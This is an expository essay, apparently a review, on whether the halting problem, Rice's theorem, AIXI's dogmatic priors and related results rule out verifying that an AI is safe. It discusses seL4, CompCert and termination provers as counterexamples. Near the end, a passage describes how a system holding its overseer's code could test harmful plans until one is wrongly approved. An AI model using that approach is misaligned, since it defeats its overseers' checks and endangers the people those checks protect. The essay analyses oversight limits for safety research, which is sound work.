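The proofs also show that AIXI is incomputable because its prior covers every environment a program could generate, including those that may stop responding. Planning ahead is not the cause, since a program can find actions as close to optimal as we like if the agent knows which environment it is in, that environment always produces a next observation with computable probabilities, and the discounting of future rewards is computable.

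Limit computability is a weaker standard than computability. A function is limit computable if a program can keep producing guesses that eventually settle on the right value, even though nobody can tell when they have settled. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) described AIXI as limit computable. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI as usually defined is not, partly because it is so hard to decide whether two actions are exactly tied. They found a limit-computable version that accepts slightly suboptimal actions and also counts rewards in futures that end. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours another variant, reflective AIXI, partly because it too has a procedure that one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer.

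### Universal priors that produce any behaviour

AIXI's prior depends on the universal machine used to measure program length. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of machine can greatly affect AIXI's behavior. They construct a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy, which is a computable rule that fixes the agent's action after every possible history.

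The construction starts from an ordinary universal prior and adds an environment that looks exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows a chosen policy. If the agent ever departs from that policy, it goes to "hell", where its reward is zero forever. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. If ε = 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that has obeyed so far believes with a probability of about 99% that disobeying leads to hell. Disobeying is then worth at most about 0.0099, so the agent obeys as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than 0.01.

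Experience cannot correct this belief. Both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it obeys, so their relative weights never change. The agent could learn the truth only by disobeying, which it has no reason to do. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for each symbol of a sequence it predicts correctly. It sticks to a policy that gets every third symbol right, although guessing by coin toss would do better.

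They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The universal machine scrambles the agent's actions with a key of m random bits, so every action has the same expected result when averaged over all the keys. All policies are then optimal, and the agent's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. This construction is more fragile because it fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

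Leike and Hutter prove that, for any policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one in every history it can lead to. So if we know only that an agent is an AIXI with a finite lifetime and some universal prior, we cannot exclude any behaviour. Intelligence in this sense does not make an agent predictable unless we also know something about its prior.

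The dogmatic prior also shows that evidence need not soon correct a prior as odd as the one in the 0.9 example. Let the policy be "answer yes to question n exactly if T halts within n steps". An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will follow this policy for as long as it expects a reward above ε, even if different answers would earn far more. Predicting whether it would ever answer yes while its expected reward stays above ε is therefore the same problem as deciding whether T halts.

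### When evidence overrides a prior

Suppose that, in the original example, people tell the system the right answer after each question. If T has not halted after five steps and the right answer to question 5 is yes, the system drops the hypothesis about T, because that hypothesis made yes impossible. If the first ten right answers are all no and T is still running, the odds in favour of the hypothesis rise from 9 to 1 to 9,216 to 1, because each no was certain if the hypothesis is true and 50% likely if a coin decides. Evidence changes the balance between hypotheses only if they disagree about something the system has observed, and ten answers cannot remove a hypothesis whose first wrong prediction is about question 1,000.

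There is still a limit on the total number of mistakes if the prior gives a weight of w to a hypothesis that yields all the right answers, and the system learns the right answer after every question. Whenever the system answers wrongly, it gave the right answer a probability of at most one half, so after k mistakes it has given the whole series of right answers a probability of at most 2^-k. That probability is also at least w. If w is one in a thousand, the system can make at most nine mistakes, however many questions people ask. This is a prediction about infinitely many answers, and it holds without any way of deciding which programs halt, though nobody can say in general when the mistakes will occur.

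Solomonoff's prior gives a positive weight to every computable sequence, so this kind of guarantee covers all of them. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) sketches a similar argument for random processes, in which a predictor with a universal prior eventually does as well as one that started with the true probabilities. This can take a long time. If the prior is based on a universal machine whose programs are all more than a million bits long, the guarantee does not rule out a million mistakes.

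No real system can have the full guarantee, because Solomonoff's prior is incomputable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no computable approximation converges in the same way. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction therefore cannot use convergence to dismiss worries about the choice of prior while also using approximations to dismiss worries about incomputability. A system could aim instead to predict every source in some limited class. According to *Things Bayes can't do* (2016), if any method learns to do this, then a Bayesian method with a suitable prior over that class does too. But if the true source lies outside the class, in some cases every prior leads to predictions far worse than the best available.

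These guarantees all concern a system that sees the right answer whatever answer it gives, but an agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier conjecture that AIXI would learn to act optimally in every computable environment. The conjecture fails for dogmatic priors and similar ones.

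Leike and Hutter describe some exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward will predict sequences well, because a threat of future punishment has no effect on it. Learning also succeeds in ergodic Markov decision processes, a class of environments where the agent can always get back to any situation and no mistake is permanent, provided that it looks further and further ahead. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, but this is a poor way to make a powerful system safe, because the agent sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

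### Which limits on the prior would help

Allowing only "natural" universal machines would require a definition of natural, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. One proposal is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but a dogmatic machine can pass this test. With ε = 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and the program that translates in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple. The proposal also does not specify which machine should be the standard.

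Restricting the hypotheses is more effective. Suppose the prior covers only patterns of yes and no that repeat after at most ten questions. Without further evidence, the system's answers must then repeat after at most 2,520 questions, because that number is divisible by every whole number from 1 to 10. Anyone who computes the first 2,520 answers therefore knows all the rest. But such a system cannot represent most of arithmetic. For example, the answers to "Is n a prime number?" have no repeating pattern, so the system would get infinitely many of them wrong.

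Intermediate restrictions on a system's prior may be enough to forecast its answers well. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about whether programs halt. The method cannot solve the halting problem, but it learns to assign accurate probabilities for large classes of well-behaved programs, such as an easily generated series of programs that all halt. If the Turing machines in a system's prior came only from classes like these, people could form reliable expectations about its answers without a procedure that works for every prior.

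Even a very simple prior is not enough to make a system predictable if the system may observe anything. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an agent whose fixed rule is to take a special action when its latest observation shows a halted Turing machine, and otherwise to do nothing. The environment shows it the successive steps of an arbitrary Turing machine. No algorithm can decide, for every such environment, whether the agent will ever take the special action, even though the agent has no prior and its rule is easy to understand.

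## Calculators and operating systems: does the argument prove too much?

The proofs about harmful programs and answering systems use hardly any facts about intelligence. If we replace "harms people" with "adds correctly", the same steps prove that no algorithm can decide which programs add correctly. If such a proof were enough to show that nobody can build a safe superintelligence, it would also show that nobody can build a reliable calculator. People have built reliable calculators for decades, so an argument with that consequence must contain a faulty step. Philosophers say that such an argument "proves too much".

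This kind of objection shows that an argument fails without showing which step is wrong. It also applies only to arguments of the same form. Someone who thinks superintelligence is different can name the difference and add it as a premise, as Alfonseca and colleagues did when they assumed that a superintelligent machine can run any program. To answer the amended argument, critics need an example of a reliable system that also satisfies the new premise.

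### An adder that works only if a machine never halts

The standard example is a program that takes two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and runs a fixed Turing machine *T* on a blank tape for *a* steps. If *T* has halted by then, the program returns *a* + *b* − 1. Otherwise it returns *a* + *b*. So the program adds every pair of numbers correctly if and only if *T* never halts. An algorithm that could determine whether any given program adds correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

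If T is the five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, the program correctly adds 2 + 2 and any other pair whose first number is smaller than 47,176,870. But it returns 50,000,000 for 50,000,000 + 1. It still gets 1 + 50,000,000 right, because only the first number determines how long T runs. If T instead searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, nobody knows whether the program always adds correctly.

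None of this is a problem for people who make calculators, because they write one program whose workings they understand, rather than collecting arbitrary programs and asking which of them add. For example, we can show that the column method children learn at school always works. Suppose it has produced the right digits and carry for the rightmost k columns. The next column combines two digits with a carry of 0 or 1, which gives 200 possible cases, and anyone can check that the method handles all of them correctly. So it is also right for k + 1 columns, and therefore for numbers of any length.

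### From all programs to this program

Jaime Sevilla and John Burden, who wrote CSER's response to Alfonseca and colleagues, were worried about how the press had summarised the paper. If the summaries were right, they argued, researchers would have to give up much of AI safety, as well as formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. Their simplest counterexample is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. They also compare verifying programs to mathematics, where we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can take any statement and either prove or disprove it.

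The analogy is close. Turing derived the undecidability of logic from the undecidability of printing in 1936, so the two limits have the same source. But the analogy is less comforting than Sevilla and Burden suggest. We can be sure of Pythagoras' theorem because somebody found a proof, but nobody has found one for Goldbach's conjecture. The analogy shows that Turing's theorem does not rule out a proof that some particular AI is safe, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will find one.

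Turing's theorem shows that no method works for all programs. The argument wrongly infers from this that no method works for a particular program. Valmari (2014) points out in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* that every halting tester fails on infinitely many programs, but no single program makes every tester fail.

### When the user supplies the machine

Engineers who need to understand only the one program they build can still face the same problem if, as with HaltHarm, its input may contain any Turing machine. The adder becomes such a program if the user enters T along with a and b. A pocket calculator avoids the problem because its users can enter only numbers and operations, not because it is one particular program.

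So the calculator objection also depends on Sevilla and Burden's second claim, that a capable AI need not run arbitrary subroutines. Calculators are not evidence for this claim because they can do very little.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accept the calculator objection and state a weaker condition. The impossibility proof does not apply, they write, if an AI's harmful behaviour does not depend on running arbitrary Turing machines on arbitrary input. The AI could still run any program, as long as the harm does not depend on the result. This weaker condition is better because a general-purpose assistant that never ran unfamiliar code would be much less useful. Operating systems are also a real example of it, since they run any program their users load.

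### An operating system with a proof

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do unlimited damage. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a small kernel of the same name, with 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. They proved that the C code always does what a written specification prescribes. It follows that the kernel never crashes and that every request a program makes to it eventually finishes, which answers a halting question about this kernel for all possible inputs.

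The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one specifies what each operation should achieve and leaves some choices open. For example, it allows the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, to pick any program that is ready. The second specifies the method, which for the scheduler is a search through lists ordered by priority. The third is the C code. Klein and colleagues proved that whenever the C code takes a step, the second description allows a matching step that leads to a corresponding state. They proved that the first description matches the steps of the second in the same way. Together, these results show that every step of the C code corresponds to behavior the abstract specification allows. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every inference.

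The proof assumes that a user's program may change any memory it can access, in any way and at any time. It therefore covers every program anyone could run on the kernel, including malicious ones, without predicting what any of them will do. A bad application or device driver can still freeze the whole computer, but Klein and colleagues say that a supervisor program, if set up correctly, can always stay in control of the rest of the system.

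The seL4 operating system kernel is a much better counterexample than a calculator. Apart from limits on memory, a computer running seL4 is universal, and no algorithm could decide which of its programs will halt, but seL4's guarantees hold anyway because they don't depend on whether a program halts. They protect areas of memory and the right to use them, which are much easier to define than "harmless to people". Klein and colleagues point out that even "secure" would need a formal definition before anyone could prove a system secure.

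Specifying, designing and writing the kernel took about two and a half person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into reusable tools and libraries. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each of the 7,500 lines of C it covered. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the total at around 500,000 lines by 2015, after the group had added features and further proofs. Klein and colleagues expected that building and proving a similar kernel would take 8 person-years, about twice their estimate for building one conventionally. In a separate document, Trustworthy Systems estimated that formally verified critical software costs $200 to $400 per line.

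Changes can also take a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions on which much of the proof relied, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. The designers had also made verification easier from the start by developing the kernel together with its proof, avoiding some features of C, and limiting the proof to computers with a single processor.

The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which translates C into machine code), the assembly code and the start-up code all worked correctly. On some types of processor, automatic tools now check the compiler's output. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of assembly code for one family of processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code as assumed to be correct. It adds that no proof holds if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

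According to the seL4 project's website, since the team finished the proof in 2009, nobody has found a violation of the specification in the verified code, while people have found small defects in every category of code that the proof does not cover. This is the project's own account, but we would expect this contrast if the proof works.

CompCert, a compiler for most of C, is another useful case because its input is a program. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, describe it as the first realistic compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates matches the source code. CompCert does not need to know whether a program will halt in order to produce a translation that behaves the same way. They also looked for places where errors could still get in, such as the formal descriptions of the source and target languages.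 An independent study quoted on the seL4 website spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert generate wrong code. As of early 2011, the version of CompCert then in development was the only compiler in the study for which this search had found no such error.

### Tools that prove that programs stop

Experts wrote the proofs for seL4 by hand, but other researchers have built programs that try to prove termination automatically. An editorial in Communications of the ACM explained that these researchers do not claim to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) explains that the tools may answer "unknown". Researchers try to make that answer rare for programs that matter.

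The traditional way to prove that a loop stops is to find a whole number that falls on every round and can never go below zero. For many loops, such a number is hard to find. One example is a loop that runs while x and y are both positive whole numbers. Each round either lowers x by 1 and sets y to whatever number the user types, or leaves x unchanged and lowers y by 1. Neither x nor y falls on every round, and y can rise by any amount. But over any stretch of one or more rounds, at least one of them is lower at the end than at the start.

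That is enough to prove that the loop stops. If it ran forever, we could label each pair of rounds "x" or "y" according to which number fell between them. By Ramsey's theorem, there would be an infinite series of rounds in which every pair has the same label. The number with that label would fall from each of those rounds to the next, forever, without going below zero, which is impossible.

Cook and colleagues say that the traditional method of proving termination never worked on large programs. The newer method works on them because a tool can assemble the argument from separate pieces. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by the same three researchers, describes a prover that can handle sections of code longer than 20,000 lines and reports experiments on device drivers.

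Such tools now compete every year. A tool called PROTON won the category for termination of C programs at SV-COMP (2026), a competition for software verifiers. Frohn (2026) reports the results of a separate termination competition, which includes systems of rules for rewriting strings of symbols. A tool called MnM found 131 new proofs in one category. In another category, the organisers added 16 new examples meant to run forever without falling into a simple loop. The tools failed on most of them, and one tool produced a faulty proof that a system terminates. People can still invent small problems that defeat the best provers, but programs written for ordinary purposes are often much easier.

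### Almost all programs and the programs people write

Perhaps hard cases are so rare that we could ignore them. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) proved a result that seems to show this. For one common kind of Turing machine, a fast algorithm correctly decides halting for nearly all programs, and the share it covers approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

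Their machines use a tape that has a left edge and extends forever to the right. The head starts on the leftmost square. If it moves left from that square, it falls off the tape and the computation ends, but this doesn't count as halting. A machine with n states has 2n instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol (0 or 1). Each instruction specifies one of n + 1 next states (including the halt state), one of two symbols to write and one of two directions to move, so there are (4(n + 1))^(2n) possible programs.

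If one of these programs is picked at random and n is very large, each of its first few steps will almost certainly lead to a state it has not visited before. Each new state has its own random instruction, which is as likely to move the head left as right, so the head follows a random walk. Half of all programs fall off the tape on the first step, and about 69% within five steps. The mathematician George Pólya proved that a random walk of this kind eventually reaches the edge with probability 1. So for large n, nearly every program falls off before it has visited any state twice, and an algorithm can check this by running the program for at most n steps.

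The algorithm succeeds because nearly all of these programs do nothing of interest. The theorem doesn't cover any program that goes through a loop, because a loop returns the program to an earlier state. This excludes even Turing's first example, the four-state machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately. The tiny remainder that the theorem leaves out contains every program that people would want to run for long.

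The result also depends on the tape having an edge for the head to fall off. For a tape that extends forever in both directions, Hamkins and Miasnikov covered only the programs that contain no instruction to halt. Each of the 2n instructions avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), so the share of such programs approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows. They left open whether anyone could cover a much larger share. Bienvenu (2015) notes that their result also implies that their universal machine is not "optimal". Roughly, this means that some other machine can express certain programs more briefly, with no fixed limit on the saving.

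Valmari describes results like this as "an anomaly stealing the result", and he invents a language to show how easy they can be to get. It is like C++, except that a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Anyone can translate a C++ program into this language by adding spaces, but almost every program in it halts at once, so a tester can get a very low failure rate with little effort. Hamkins and Miasnikov make a similar point about C++ itself. Far more texts have a syntax error than are free of one, so if we counted them all as programs, almost every program would do nothing.

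Other languages give the opposite result. Valmari considers languages in which a program may end with a block of raw data that it can read. Suppose each program receives its own text as input and the tester never answers wrongly. Then, for each such language, every tester must leave at least some fixed positive share of programs undecided once the programs are long enough. That share depends on the language, not the tester. Whether "most programs" are easy therefore depends on how we write and count them.

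Neither kind of count is strong evidence about software that people write, because nobody picks programs at random. Programmers try to write useful programs that they can understand, so many of their programs are easier to analyse than their length suggests. The evidence from seL4 and the termination provers is therefore more relevant, though it comes from software that people wrote line by line.

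### Who has to prove what

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that the computability argument leaves room for reliable calculators and, in principle, for safe AI. But they argue that anyone who wants to run a powerful AI system must show that it is safe, and that, strictly speaking, this is possible only if the system cannot run every Turing machine. Highly developed intelligence plausibly includes the ability to do so, and they cite work that attributes this ability to language models. Unlike calculator makers, AI developers must therefore find reliable ways to build highly intelligent systems without this ability, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no promising strategy for doing so.

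We expect engineers to show that a bridge will stand because people die if it falls. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on developers of a superintelligence for the same reason, which would apply even if the halting problem were solvable.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark in a footnote that programs which behave as intended in all circumstances are very rare. For example, when Klein and colleagues compared the C code of the seL4 kernel with its detailed specification, they found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had been found by testing, early use and automatic analysis. The bugs were mostly simple slips by expert programmers, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

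The requirement that a safe system must not be universal goes beyond the condition Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave earlier in the essay, and the computability result does not support it. A computer running seL4 can run any program that fits in its memory, and people have still proved some of its properties. Meeting the requirement would not be enough to make a system safe either, because a simple program can harm people every time it runs without being universal. Developers would have to show that no computation the system might run can lead to harm, which depends on what the system does with the results.

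In a shorter restatement, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn repeats the stronger requirement and adds that complex computation is unpredictable by default. One reader objected that most people working on alignment had long since given up on guarantees. Kuhn answered that nobody can give a system good values without predicting some of its behaviour, so anyone who hoped alignment would avoid the problem of prediction should become more pessimistic. He said the dispute was not about how certain predictions can be.

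This seems right. Developers need evidence about what an AI will do in situations they have not tested to know that it has learned the goals they intended. But they need to predict only some aspects of its behaviour, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that nobody needs to foresee every output.

### Whether a mind can predict its own deliberation

The essay also contains what Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the self-prediction argument, which is about one highly intelligent system rather than all programs. If the argument worked, it would show that such a system differs from a calculator in a way that matters for safety. It concerns a safety predictor, a method for telling whether a system's behaviour will stay within a set of acceptable outcomes.

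1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty, where "predict" means knowing the result before deliberating.
2. If a safety predictor existed for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of deliberations that make unacceptable outcomes more or less likely.
3. So there can be no such predictor.

They defend the second step with three further claims. They say that a safety predictor would reveal the results of the relevant deliberations, that a sufficiently intelligent system can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and that a safety predictor must be simpler than the system whose safety it predicts. The idea is that a system with a predictor could cut its own deliberation short, whereas the result of real deliberation depends on going through the reasons.

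They offer no proof of the first premise and rely on its intuitive appeal. They say it does not conflict with determinism. An outsider who knew the state of someone's brain in enough detail might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. But the person could not use this method as a shortcut, because working through the brain's mechanics takes far more computation than making the choice.

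The premise is plausible if it means that a system cannot predict everything about a decision before making it. The argument needs more than that, because a safety predictor only has to establish one fact about the decision. A chess program may need an hour to choose a move, and there may be no quicker way to find out which move it will choose. It can still predict from the start that the move will be legal, because it considers only legal moves. That prediction does not shorten its search for a move. The self-prediction argument goes from "the system cannot predict its decisions in general" to "the system cannot predict this fact about its decisions", which is very close to the faulty step in the argument about calculators.

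Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that an advanced AI would deliberate about whether to do harm, while a chess program never considers an illegal move. This difference is real, and nobody knows how to list harmless actions the way programmers can generate the legal moves in chess. But the difficulty comes from defining harm and building a system that avoids it, not from the nature of deliberation.

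Their contrast between deliberation and calculation is doubtful too. Some calculations also have no known shortcut, including the runs of many small Turing machines. People can still be certain of some facts about the results in advance. For example, someone who starts a year-long calculation of a single decimal digit knows the answer will be between 0 and 9.

The claims behind the second premise also have problems. To use a predictor on itself, a system needs not only intelligence but also the predictor, an accurate description of itself and whatever inputs the prediction depends on. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider designing AI so that it cannot obtain its own code or run the predictor, but they call this ad hoc and say nobody knows how to do it. They may be right that it would be hard to keep such things from a very capable system. But a system that read a correct proof of its own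 safety would only learn something true about itself. A contradiction would arise only if the system could then do what the proof rules out, in which case the proof would have been incorrect.

The claim that a predictor must be simpler than the system it predicts is probably the weakest part of the argument. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a predictor that is "stupid but complex", but dismiss it because they see no reason to think one could exist. The seL4 proof is already something like this for ordinary software. It is many times longer than the code it verifies, and checking it takes no intelligence. Klein and colleagues say that an independent checker would need only a few hundred lines of code. It is unknown whether anyone could produce such a proof for an advanced AI, but the example shows that a method of establishing safety can be larger than the system it covers without being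 another intelligent system that itself needs checking.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also limit the conclusion. People often predict their own decisions, such as not having ice cream for dinner, with high probability, so the argument does not apply to predictors that give probabilities. It would rule out only provable safety. They would still want proof that a probabilistic predictor's errors stay within a stated margin, but they know of no reliable way to prove this for systems likely to have general intelligence.

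They add another obstacle, the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. On their reading, anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must have the same structure as that system. A controller for a superintelligence would then be about as complex as the superintelligence, and just as hard to trust. But if the theorem meant this, it would also rule out controllers that already work. A thermostat keeps a room warm without reproducing the movement of the air, and a kernel of about 10,000 lines keeps much larger programs out of memory they aren't allowed to use. A controller only has to track what matters for the quantity it controls. A thermostat controls one temperature, but nobody has found a comparably simple quantity that would stay within limits whenever people were safe from a superintelligence.

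## Finite computers, time limits and traits such as harmlessness

Real computers have limited memory and time, unlike Turing machines, but this weakens the impossibility argument less than it seems to, because finite memory mostly replaces an impossible task with a hopelessly long one. Rice's theorem covers only the function that a program computes, while whether a program harms people also depends on what it controls and how fast it runs. This also weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the proof that harm is undecidable does not depend on Rice's theorem.

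### A machine with finite memory must stop or repeat itself

A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n configurations, where memory includes everything that affects its next step. If it receives no input after it starts, each configuration determines the next. A computer still running after 2^n steps must therefore have repeated a configuration, and it will loop forever. For example, a three-bit computer that is still running after eight steps will never stop.

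A halting tester for such computers needs little memory, because it can run just two copies of the program, with one taking two steps for every step of the other. If the program stops, the faster copy will stop first. If the program loops, the two copies will eventually be in the same configuration at the same moment.

This can take impractically long. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, which allows 2^(8 billion) configurations, or about 10^(2.4 billion). A computer that had taken 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang could by now have gone through every configuration of only 118 bits, which is less than 15 bytes. Marvin Minsky warned in 1967 that numbers this large make arguments based only on a machine being finite unreliable.

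Many programs stop or loop long before they reach the limit, and people can settle many others by reading the code. Those programs would be easy even with unlimited memory. For the hard ones, finite memory can make the halting question less interesting without making the original problem easier. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stops with an error message when its numbers no longer fit in memory. We know that it will halt, but not whether it will find a counterexample first.

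The argument about repetition also holds only if the computer is closed. A program that waits for someone to press a key may stay in one configuration for hours and then stop. We can still decide whether any series of inputs leads a finite computer to a forbidden configuration. We mark the starting configuration, then every configuration that some input can lead to from there, and so on until there is nothing new to mark. This takes too long for the same reason as before. An AI system with an internet connection might also rent more memory or store notes on other computers, so its own memory may not be the relevant limit.

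### Harm within a time limit

Whether a program halts within a time limit is decidable, even if its memory is unlimited. As *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* points out, we can run the program for that long. The same method works for HaltHarm, the program that harms people if and only if another program halts. To find out whether it will do harm within t steps, we replace its call to HarmHumans with an instruction that sets a flag, run it for t steps, and check whether the flag is set. This is easy only because the harmful part is labelled. With an AI system, we would also have to recognise which outputs are harmful, and running the program does not show what effects they will have in the world.

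The task takes much longer if the system receives inputs. With one byte of input at each step, there are 256^100, or about 10^241, possible series of inputs for the first 100 steps. If the series is known, one simulation is enough, but it may finish no sooner than the system itself.

That delay matters less if operators can let the system finish in isolation and examine its output before releasing it. This would not work for a system that has to brake a car. It also misses harm that begins at step t + 1, or that follows months later from an output that looked harmless.

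### Predictors that have less time than the system

Predicting a fast system in time requires a method that is quicker than running it. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that no such general method can exist. He wants to explain why people feel free, but his proof applies to any program that makes yes-or-no decisions by a deadline. If the program has not answered by then, the decision counts as no. Every decision is therefore computable, and the proof concerns only how long the computation takes.

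Suppose a predictor is meant to be right about every system and always finishes within a million steps. The contrary system, which runs the predictor on itself and gives the opposite answer, now has to finish before a deadline. If the rest of its work takes another thousand steps, then with a deadline of at least 1,001,000 steps it answers in time and the prediction is wrong. If the deadline is too early for the system to finish running the predictor, the argument fails.

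Lloyd gives the predictor and the system the same time limit, which leaves out the few extra steps that the contrary system needs. The difference is small, but it explains why no contradiction arises when the predictor has enough extra time to run any system up to the system's deadline and report what happened. Lloyd cites a result by the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that, for a limit of T steps, about T² steps are enough to compute the contrary answers. For a million-step limit, that is about a trillion steps, ignoring a constant factor.

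*Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes Lloyd's broader conclusion that a decider cannot know her decision in advance without effectively simulating the whole process. But the proof shows only that a general method must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. If a system counts to a billion and then answers yes to every question, anyone who reads its code can predict its answer in seconds.

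These results matter for oversight because developers may want to check a large program with a smaller one that uses little computing power. If the systems being checked have enough extra time to run the overseer themselves, no overseer can always finish sooner than they do and be right about all of them. An overseer may still work if it can answer "I don't know" or only has to check systems of a certain design.

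A system with more computing power than its overseer creates a more practical problem. If it has the overseer's code, it can test one harmful plan after another until it finds one that the overseer would approve. Suppose the overseer wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million, and the system needs a second to test each plan. If it tries plans at random, it will take about 12 days on average to find one that passes.

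Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a stronger claim about weak overseers, those that judge a program only by its behaviour on a fixed set of inputs. Changing what the program does on an input outside the set will not change the overseer's verdict. This is true for every fixed set of tests.

But he then argues that every verifier that finishes must have this weakness, because no algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs. He overlooks verifiers that read the program's code. The proof that column addition works, for example, covers numbers of every length, and a person can check it in a few minutes. He also argues that an overseer able to represent everything a general AI might do would have to be universal, and therefore a general AI itself. That does not follow either, since Minsky's seven-state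 machine is universal but is not a general AI.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and computers of every size

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that finiteness does not make verification possible, using a theorem that the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. A structure is a collection of objects together with the relations between them, and first-order sentences describe structures using words such as "every", "some", "and" and "not". For example, "if these objects stand in a line, one of them comes last" is true of every finite collection that contains at least one object, but not of the whole numbers, which have no last member.

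The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a table with a row for each step of M and a column for each square of its tape. The sentence requires that:

- the first row shows M at the start of its run;
- each later row follows from the one before it by M's instructions;
- M has halted in some row.

If M halts, the record of its run is a finite table that fits the description; otherwise, no finite table fits it. The sentence "there is no such table" is therefore true in all finite structures if and only if M runs forever, so an algorithm that could decide whether any given sentence is true in all finite structures would solve the halting problem.

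No algorithm can even list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, because running such an algorithm alongside any program M would settle whether M halts.

Gumbau Mezquita treats the finite structures as possible configurations of hardware and environment, and the sentence as a safety requirement. He grants that an exhaustive search can determine whether any one fixed configuration meets the requirement. But he argues that a useful guarantee must cover every configuration, because a system that changes itself may end up in one that nobody has checked. He directs this argument at Melo and colleagues, who claimed in 2025 that limiting AI to machines that always halt would make alignment decidable.

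The theorem is correct but does not refute the appeal to finiteness, because it covers finite structures of every size. People who appeal to finiteness usually mean that there is a largest size, such as the most memory anyone could ever build. With a largest size and a fixed list of relations, the problem is decidable, because there are only finitely many different structures and an algorithm could check them one at a time. This would take far too long in practice, since a single two-place relation among 20 objects can hold in 2^400, or about 10^120, different ways.

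Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking "all configurations up to size n, for all n" is the same as checking every finite structure. That is right, but the argument from finiteness depends on an upper limit on size, and "for all n" removes that limit.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Turing's, rules out only a general method. There may still be a proof that a particular program meets a safety requirement on computers of every size, just as there is a proof of the sentence about objects in a line.

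The theorem does rule out a general way to check guarantees meant to hold on computers of every size, even if each computer is finite. This matters because developers often move programs to bigger computers. For example, the faulty adder runs the five-state machine for as many steps as its first input and goes wrong once that machine has halted, after 47,176,870 steps. On a computer that limits numbers to 25 bits, the largest input is 33,554,431, so the adder is always correct. At 26 bits, it gets some sums wrong. Testing every possible sum on the smaller computer would not reveal the fault.

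Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one fixed environment can be too hard in the worst case, because the problem is PSPACE-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. He gives the example of chess, where a correct move always exists but no computer could work through all of the roughly 10^44 positions.

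He also claims that any method must take at least exponential time, assuming that P is not equal to PSPACE. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it. His conclusion would not follow even if it were true, because some running times grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than any exponential function. PSPACE-hardness also describes how the time needed for the worst cases grows as problems get larger without limit, so it does not show how hard it would be to check one system of fixed size.

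### Whether harm depends only on the function a program computes

Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, and harmlessness is not always such a property. A program that prints "OPEN" is harmless if the output goes to a screen but may kill people if the output goes to the floodgate of a dam, though the program computes the same function in both cases. Even in a fixed environment, two programs that compute the same function can differ in the harm they do, because one may issue the right command a minute too late.

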